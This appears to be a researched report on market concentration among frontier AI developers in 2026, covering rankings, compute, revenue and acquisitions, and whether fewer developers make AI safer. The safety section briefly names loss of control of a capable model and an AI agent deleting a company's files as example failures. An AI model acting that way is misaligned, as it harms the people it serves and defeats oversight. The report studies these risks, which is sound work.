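The best models come from two companies. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. In the 27 October 2026 version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57, and the two companies held all of the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the best score for an open-weight model (one that its developer lets anyone download and run), with 46. Moonshot had announced the model as open-weight but had not yet released it.

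Below the top two, the order changes quickly. In early September Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third, followed by SpaceXAI (the AI business of SpaceX, formerly xAI), the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI, and then Google in seventh. Less than eight weeks later Google was third, although a change in the tests may account for part of its rise. Other developers also catch up with any given model fairly soon. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, slightly further behind than in October 2025.

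The leading developers are closer together in computing power. The table shows estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which converts each developer's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
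| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest ran smaller developers' models or systems such as the one that chooses what people see on Instagram.

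Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use.

Revenue is concentrated in the two laboratories that make the best models, Anthropic and OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue at about $105 billion a year by August 2026. It cites estimates for the whole generative AI industry of $175 billion in June and nearly $200 billion by August, which would give them between 53% and 60%. Their true share could be lower, because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. No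 other company specialising in models had reached $1 billion a year at last report.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800. OpenAI and Anthropic alone contribute between 1,460 and 1,900 when shares are measured by revenue. When shares are measured by computing power, the five developers in the table would score about 2,200 if they were the only users of AI chips, but they contribute only about 330 to the worldwide total. The 2,200 figure is right only if the chips that other companies use could not easily be switched to frontier models.

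There seems to be no published count of researchers by employer. The deals moved few people compared with the thousands who work at the largest developers. Google took 32 from Character.AI and about 40 from Windsurf. But headcount is a poor guide when a few people matter far more than the rest. One of the 32, Noam Shazeer, became a technical leader of Gemini. The evidence suggests that the deals moved some exceptional people into big tech, but it doesn't show that they gave big tech most of the field's talent.

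The last measure is distribution. Nine of the 12 AI startups in a 2025 report by the research group SOMO offered their models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, according to Euronews (2025). This can narrow a customer's choice. When the European Parliament chose Anthropic's Claude to manage its digital archives, it could consider only models available through Amazon's cloud, which held an EU contract. Twelve startups are a small sample, and a startup can use more than one cloud.

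### Did the buyers catch up?

If the deals concentrated capability in the buyers, the buyers should have gained on the leading developers afterwards. Microsoft, Meta and Google arguably have, but there is little sign that Amazon has.

Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models when it hired Inflection's team in March 2024. In November 2026 it released seven models of its own (Microsoft AI, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who came from Inflection, also disclosed that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on an OpenAI test of how well a model predicts text (Faisal, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, 2026). Lower scores are better on this test. GPT-4 had scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8.

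Suleyman described MAI-2 Base as "in the same ballpark" as the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 53 for the two best models. A base model needs much more training to become a useful product, so the comparison does not show that Microsoft's finished products are equally close to OpenAI's. Still, Microsoft now looks like a near-frontier developer, which it was not before the deal. The Inflection team probably helped, but so did Microsoft's money, its data centres and its long partnership with OpenAI.

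Meta had the clearest need to catch up. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, two months before it invested in Scale AI and hired Alexandr Wang. By September 2026 its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, five points behind the leaders. But Meta also took other steps that it could have taken without buying 49% of Scale AI. It offered very high pay to researchers at other companies, promised its new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", and rented extra computing capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

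Neither Amazon nor Microsoft was among the seven highest-ranked developers in the September list, although Amazon had hired most of Adept's team more than two years earlier.

Google's purchase of DeepMind is the best evidence that an acquisition can create a leading AI developer. Google bought the British laboratory in 2014 and later merged it with its own AI researchers to form the group that now makes Gemini. However, this took almost a decade, and Google had strong researchers of its own throughout.

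When a deal helps Meta or Microsoft catch up, more companies can build advanced models, so capability becomes less concentrated. But the deals do change the kind of company that remains. Of the seven developers at the top of the September list, only Anthropic and OpenAI were American companies that did not belong to a larger business. If one of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had stayed independent and reached the frontier, there would have been three. The evidence on how those startups were doing makes this unlikely for any one of them, but even a small chance of a third such company matters when there are only two.

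### The cost of competing

Frontier AI might have ended up with few developers even if nobody had bought a startup. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the market tends toward concentration because developing a foundation model is very expensive, while serving each additional customer is comparatively cheap. A developer with many customers can spread the initial cost across them and charge less than a smaller rival.

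Suppose it costs $10 billion a year to keep a model competitive, and a billion customers each pay $30 a year more than it costs to serve them. That leaves $30 billion a year for development, enough for three developers to break even. If the cost of development doubles, only one can break even. If the number of customers also doubles, three can again. Competition would probably also lower prices, so fewer developers could break even.

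OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, but the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5 times between the start of 2026 and August. With costs and revenue both rising, it is hard to say whether the market has room for more or fewer developers than it did a year ago. If the market has no room for a developer, blocking its merger would not keep it going for long.

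A new developer also needs specialised AI chips, most of which Nvidia supplies. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, lists this need first among the barriers to entry. Küsters and Kullas, in *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, still consider computing power the most significant bottleneck, and conclude that Nvidia's dominance has increased since 2024 despite competition from Google's chips and new cloud companies.

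Computing power could become more concentrated even without acquisitions if some companies expand theirs faster than others. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power and expand it a third faster each year than everyone else. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI does not present this as a forecast, but OpenAI did grow at about that rate in 2025.

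Chinese developers are the main challenge to the view that computing power explains who leads in AI. China owns only a small fraction of the world's AI chips, yet in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the index, at about a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. A developer can evidently get close to the frontier with much less hardware than the leaders have, but staying close seems to be harder. By late October the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one was 12 points, though the new version of the index uses different tests. Computing power probably matters more for reaching the frontier first than for following a few months later.

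### Investments by cloud companies

Anthropic and OpenAI could afford to stay independent partly because cloud companies paid for much of their growth. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), an FTC staff report, examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered all five companies to provide information, so its staff could see terms the companies had not published.

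The cloud companies received large financial stakes in the laboratories and rights to some of their revenue. To varying degrees, they also gained rights to be consulted, some control over decisions, and some exclusivity. In return, the laboratories received money and cheaper computing power, but they had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services, so that portion returned to the investor as sales.

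The FTC's staff thought the partnerships could leave other startups short of computing power and engineers, and make it expensive for a laboratory to change supplier. They also said a cloud company might learn technical and commercial secrets from a laboratory whose products compete with its own. The study did not measure whether any of these effects had occurred.

The laboratories have since become less dependent on individual investors. OpenAI signed cloud contracts with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and it also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic has added CoreWeave and SpaceX as suppliers alongside Amazon and Google. But there are still few suppliers, and several make competing models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI products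 by giving them better prices or priority access to its chips.

These partnerships increased the number of frontier developers, because neither laboratory could easily have paid for its training runs out of early sales. They also gave a few cloud companies influence over developers they do not own. The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton argue that market power in AI "limits entry and variety", lowers the wages of workers whom AI displaces, and raises the price of AI. If they are right, influence over the supply of computing power could matter even if the number of laboratories stays the same.

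SpaceX is an unusual case because it is both a developer and a supplier. It absorbed xAI, which Elon Musk also controlled, so the merger did not remove an independent rival. SpaceX then began renting out data centres that it had built for its own models. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on computing power in all of 2025. SpaceX still intends to compete and is enlarging Colossus 2 for its own use. But the rental contract, which involved no acquisition, moved far more computing power from one frontier developer to another than any of the licence-and-hire deals did.

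### New companies and new buyers

Researchers who leave a large developer can start a rival. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, now one of the two leading laboratories, in 2021. The company matched OpenAI within a few years, which is strong evidence that a lead in talent need not last.

Newer companies are further behind the frontier. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. On 20 November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave the company's new open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini, a score of 20. The model is small and does well for its size, so its score probably understates what the company can do. But a company with enough chips to train a frontier model would have a strong reason to release one.

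Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, shows how large the gap in computing power has become. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates from Reflection's two main contracts that Reflection has 0.08 to 0.12 gigawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI had at least 15 times as much at the end of 2025, with 1.9 gigawatts. Under one contract, Reflection must pay SpaceX $150 million a month until 2029. A young company with bills that large depends heavily on its next round of investment, which helps explain why Reflection has discussed a takeover with Nvidia.

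People leave large companies to found AI startups, but the large companies sometimes get them back, as Google did with Shazeer. High turnover is weak evidence against concentration if the large companies end up buying the startups.

Purchases by the leading laboratories could increase concentration more than big tech's purchases, because they add to companies that are already ahead. So far the laboratories have mostly bought makers of tools and applications, such as NextSlide and Pierre Computer Company, neither of which was developing a frontier model. But if either laboratory bought Reflection or Thinking Machines, the deal would remove one of the few new American companies trying to train advanced models independently.

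### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would barely change any measure of models, computing power or revenue. It matters for distribution, because more than 200,000 companies use the site to find, test, adapt and run AI models. A developer who publishes an open model elsewhere will have more trouble getting people to notice it.

Nvidia says it is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. After the purchase, it would own the site where developers choose models, supply many of those models, and sell most of the chips that run them.

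Hugging Face did not have to sell to survive. Estrada reported that the company has said it is close to making a profit. An S&P Global analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) said it "likely needs deeper pockets to scale". That is a reason to raise money, but not necessarily to sell to the dominant chipmaker.

When announcing the deal, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that developers would be free to choose their own models, software, cloud services and chips, and that the site would continue to support models "from every model builder". The announcement did not say how long these broad promises would last or who would enforce them. Nvidia could also technically keep them while making its own products easier to use, for example by ranking models that run well on its chips higher in search results or by taking longer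 to fix faults on rival chips.

Nvidia would have a financial reason to steer developers towards its own chips. Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million a year, while Nvidia's was about $216 billion in its last financial year. If steering developers raised Nvidia's sales by even 0.1%, the extra revenue would exceed all of Hugging Face's. The risk of losing Hugging Face's revenue if customers left would therefore do little to deter Nvidia. Its main reason for restraint would be that developers, who influence chip purchases, might move to another site.

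Stan reported that the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". A longer investigation, begun under President Biden, already covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells its chips. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of Reuters reporting, says officials have examined Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips work more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. Officials are also trying to find out whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors.

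That last question bears directly on Hugging Face, because Nvidia's promise of neutrality deserves less trust if it has used one essential product to sell customers others. An investigation isn't evidence that it did, and many investigations end without a lawsuit. SchedMD may be the more useful test, because Nvidia also promised to keep that company's software open when it bought the company in 2025. Regulators can check whether users of rival chips have had worse service since.

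In Europe, ten civil society organisations have asked competition authorities to investigate the purchase. They argue that open models were supposed to free Europe from depending on a few American model developers, and that Nvidia could make Europe depend on its chips instead. The argument is reasonable, but much of that dependence already exists. Most developers use Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, which does not run on other companies' hardware, and blocking the deal would not change that. But a neutral Hugging Face could make it easier for developers to try other chips.

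The purchase could also make frontier AI less concentrated. Open-weight models are the main alternative to the closed models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run them, because most will need its chips. Huang and Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, signed a letter in 2026 urging the US government to support open models while some officials were considering restrictions, according to Fortune (2026). Delangue had earlier said that "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI", as HotHardware's *It's Official* recalled, and then approached Nvidia about a sale. His warning is compatible with selling to Nvidia if the danger comes mainly from the closed laboratories, but is harder to reconcile with the sale if the danger also comes from the company that sells chips to nearly everyone.

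Nvidia abandoned a similar purchase in 2022, its $40 billion bid for the chip designer Arm, after authorities in the US and Europe objected. Many companies use Arm's designs and would have had great difficulty replacing them. A developer can copy an open model to another website in a few hours, but moving the audience is much harder because each developer has a reason to stay where the others are. The Next Web (2026) suggests judging Nvidia's promises by whether models and tools for competing chips remain as easy to publish and find as they are now. That would be a fair test, but nobody can apply it until Nvidia owns the site, when a remedy would be harder to impose.

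## Does safety improve or suffer when there are fewer independent developers?

The effect on safety depends on the danger. With fewer frontier developers, one of them is probably less likely to cause a disaster that harms everyone, for example by losing control of a very capable model. But there are also fewer teams looking for safety methods that work, and fewer rivals with a reason to expose a dangerous product. Economic models mostly predict that safety improves with fewer developers, but nobody has tested them on real AI companies, and they leave out much of what rivals might contribute. Developers could get some of the benefits of merging by cooperating instead, though in the United States this may break antitrust law.

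### Why a crowded race could be more dangerous

Much of the research on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

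A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is an extra risk *ε* of causing a disaster, but the team bears it only if it wins. With *n* equal teams, that happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

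*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while five choose a safety level of only 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Each team in a crowded race expects to lose, so it has less reason to worry about what would happen if it won.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capabilities are public, the best team always wins and chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second-best team. That is the most caution it can take without tempting the second team to overtake it.

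The table shows the chance of disaster when *e* is 0.5. A team can win by skipping precautions when *μ* is low, but skill matters much more when *μ* is high.

| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 6, two teams | *μ* = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

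More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the best way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge.

However, under the formula for public capabilities, a deal can increase the danger even if it removes a competitor. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead, so that its safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the second-best developer buys a startup and halves the gap, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. Microsoft and Meta were behind the leaders when they hired startup teams, so in this model their deals could have made the race more dangerous. A purchase that put the leader further ahead would reduce the danger.

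### Luck and computing power

In Armstrong's model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two countries. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first country's chance of winning is exp(*mk*₁)/[exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)], where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. When *m* is very large, the higher score wins almost every time, as in Armstrong's model. When *m* is small, cutting corners does little to improve a country's chances, and both countries take more precautions.

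Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. For AI, the number of developers may therefore matter less than whether a lead of a few months brings a lasting advantage, which nobody yet knows.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add the cost of computing power. Each developer divides what it buys between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ):

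- performance: *p* = *BX*ₚ^*β*
- safety: *s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance. The most important term, *θ*, measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' combined performance.

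If all developers are alike, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely whenever *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, because they then improve capability faster than safety. Making computing power cheaper for only one developer can be much better. If its advantage is large enough, nobody can compete, and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. But a small advantage may only intensify the race. When *θ* is high, subsidizing the weaker developer so that it can catch up tends to reduce safety.

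A startup that gains access to its buyer's data centres receives something like this subsidy. The effect on safety would depend on whether the startup and its new owner were already ahead. These results also assume that the prize for winning is fixed, so a dominant developer has no reason to keep improving performance once its rivals have given up.

### How much would one fewer developer help?

Two 2026 papers model how the number of companies affects safety. One, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), covers companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share of those resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. Above a certain number of companies, each keeps racing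 even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because dropping out would give up its chance of winning without protecting it from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. A believable promise by one company to go slowly can also improve welfare because, as the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains, that company's competitors should then slow down too.

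*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates the chance of catastrophe after AI can automate machine-learning engineering but before it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 53% |
| Three laboratories race | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 81% |
| One of three slows down alone | 57% |
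| All three follow a common limit on research | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison between the rows is more useful. Going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common limit lowers it by 69. If the starting figure is 25%, a common limit still lowers it to about 4%.

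The difference comes from what each laboratory gains by hurrying. In Gan's model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, *κ* is how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. For three laboratories this threshold is 8.3%, of which 7.5 points come from the second term, the incentive to arrive first. For a single laboratory it is 0.25%, so a monopolist would be as cautious as three laboratories that followed a common limit.

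A real monopolist might be less cautious than the one in Gan's model, which covers only one country's laboratories. It would still be competing with foreign developers, and the best Chinese AI models are a few months behind the American ones. Gan's model also assumes that adding a laboratory creates no extra hazard if everyone keeps to the same pace. When Gan instead assumed that each new laboratory brings its own hazard, laboratories sometimes raced less hard as their number grew, but the total risk still rose with every laboratory up to the fifth.

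In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This would have left one fewer competing developer without an acquisition. But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival qualified, and it left the details to later agreements. Euronews reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, although the charter was still on its website in June.

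### What rivals can contribute

Competition can also push developers to be safer if careless developers lose customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which unsafe developers have some chance of being found out and losing their market.

Suppose two careful developers each have half of a market. One of them could work twice as fast by skipping precautions, which would raise its share to two thirds. If the chance of being exposed is *p*, and exposure would lose it every customer, its expected share is (1 − *p*) × 2/3. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions, skipping them benefits the developer only if *p* is below one quarter. Rivals can raise *p*, because they have the skill to find a dangerous flaw and a commercial reason to publicise it. A monopolist has no such rivals, and its customers could not switch to another developer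 if a flaw were exposed.

Drug companies compete intensely but rarely neglect safety to be first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval rules, legal liability, and doctors and patients who strongly prefer medicines with a proven record. AI developers face little of this pressure, and customers find it hard to judge how safe a model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many possible harms fall on people other than the customer, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them.

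Competition on safety is therefore likely to work best against failures that customers notice and suffer from, such as an AI agent deleting a company's files. It protects much less against a model helping a stranger make a biological weapon, at least until a disaster has happened.

Rivals may also try different safety methods, and this variety can itself reduce the pressure to hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release an AI product immediately or test it for longer. Being first brings a larger market share, but this matters most if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, since the rival would have to withdraw an unsafe product anyway. Similar products are more likely to be safe or unsafe together, which makes a premature release more tempting.

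In the same model, competition can also delay releases. If testing reveals little and the products are very similar, each company may wait for the other to release first and learn from what happens. Choi and colleagues consider this a problem too, because both companies could do better by releasing early.

### Why both sides can be right

Suppose three developers use independent safety approaches, each with a 30% chance of failing. If one success is enough to protect everyone, a disaster happens only when all three fail, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. If one failure is enough to harm everyone, the world is safe only when all three succeed, so the chance of disaster is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 65.7%. With a single developer, the chance of disaster is 30% in both cases.

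Real approaches are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers train models in similar ways. The table also includes a case with a 10% chance of a common flaw that defeats every approach at once. Each approach still fails 30% of the time overall, so its chance of failing for some other reason is lower than in the independent case.

| Number of approaches | Disaster if all fail | With a common flaw | Disaster if any fails | With a common flaw |
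|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 9% | 14% | 51% | 46% |
| Three | 2.7% | 11% | 65.7% | 58% |

A shared flaw removes much of the benefit of having several approaches, because the chance of disaster cannot fall below 10% however many developers there are. A third developer that copies the other two therefore adds much less protection than one with a new method.

Losing control of a powerful model is the clearest example of a failure that could harm everyone. A model helping someone make a biological weapon is another, since an attacker can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. The danger is especially hard to undo with open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

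One developer's safety advance can protect everyone if that developer shares it and the others use it. The advance could be a better training method, a test that reveals hidden flaws, or a tool that finds and repairs security holes in software. But if competition makes companies keep their safety research secret, each company's advances may protect only its own customers.

Even a shared safety method may not make AI safer if developers use it to move faster. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, from Modeling Cooperation, describes a model of this effect by Trager, Bova and colleagues. A safety breakthrough makes a system of a given capability safer, so companies can build a more capable one at the same risk as before. In some cases competition cancels the whole benefit. The benefit remains when companies are already building the most capable systems they can, because they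 cannot easily respond by going faster.

Many everyday harms fit neither case. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, it mostly harms its own users. Three equal developers would harm as many people on average as one, but a flaw in a single dominant model would affect all its users at once. Jensen and colleagues also consider races in which only the winner can cause a disaster. If all the developers in such a race are equally careful, the chance of disaster is 30% regardless of how many there are. Armstrong's model works this way, so adding teams increases the danger only because teams then take fewer precautions.

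The number of developers and how careful each one is can have opposite effects on safety. Suppose a merger would leave one developer with a 30% chance of failure. If any single failure is a disaster, three separate developers are equally safe only if competition lowers each one's chance of failure to about 11%, which is a lot to expect. If disaster requires all three to fail, each could be so rushed that it had a 67% chance of failure, and the overall risk would be no higher than with the single careful developer.

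The best arrangement would therefore have many safety methods but few companies that could cause a catastrophe. A merger between two frontier developers may reduce both numbers, whereas buying a small startup may reduce only the number of methods.

### What safety policies say about rivals

Companies' own policies give some direct evidence that competition affects how careful they are. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back some dangerous work regardless of what rivals did. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other companies continued. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and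 would publicly announce any adjustment.

Kaplan's claim seems too strong, given Gan's figures. When one of three laboratories slows to the common limit, the other two also slow somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. But Gan assumes all three are equally careful. If the most careful laboratory is the one that slows down, it leaves the lead to companies that take more risks, and the benefit could shrink or disappear.

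These clauses show that companies want to be free to respond to rivals, but not that any company has released a less safe model in response to one. It is also hard to tell whether the competitive pressure is real, since a company that wanted weaker rules for other reasons could blame its competitors.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The effect may not be the same size in companies, whose boards have far more to lose than the participants did.

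Theory is less clear about laggards. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging country that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, will not deploy a risky technology until it catches up. That is some reason to worry about deals that help a laggard catch up.

### Can developers cooperate without merging?

Developers could agree on precautions and still keep their own teams and safety methods. Testing each other's models is a modest way to start. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in mid-2025 and published the results that August. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies later came close to such a deal, and that OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears among its employees and others.

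Cross-testing uses a rival's ability to find flaws. But two companies that test each other regularly might learn to be lenient, and a company can limit what its rival sees.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body to set safety standards. They want to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards would reduce the advantage of skipping a test that everyone else performs. But a body they control could also write rules that suit the three companies or that smaller developers cannot afford to follow.

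On 29 September 2026 those three companies, together with Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

It also sets no limit on speed, which Gan argues restricts what it can achieve. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every laboratory uses for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories respond by racing harder. Adding a common limit on research lowers the chance to about 4%. The model does not test how well audits work, so it may underestimate the benefit of an accord that led companies to find and fix serious flaws.

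Competitors may sometimes slow down without an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once AI capability moves ahead of it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Both companies race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

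Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a large lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend openness about models that companies use internally but have not released. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer than private information unless small leads are very decisive. Openness looks worthwhile overall, though it could make a winner-take-all race more dangerous if two developers learn that they are almost level.

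### The antitrust problem

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

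Agreements between competitors to produce less are usually illegal under the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, and some legal experts think a coordinated pause could count as such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. Altman said companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Lehane pointed out that airlines already share safety information, and the Obama administration made clear that companies may share information about cyberattacks.

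On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions worth less, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their lead lawyer also argued that private agreements between powerful companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

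The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything, although the private cooperation Lehane described could give the plaintiffs more to investigate. The case may still discourage cooperation long before a court decides it, because company lawyers tend to be cautious about any meeting that could become evidence.

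Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standards bodies under a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Shared tests should therefore be easier to defend legally than a joint limit on how fast each company develops its models. In Gan's model, however, the speed limit reduces the danger most.

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law. But Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since both could protect them from new competitors. The Trump administration has since dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposed cooperation "a cartel by another name".

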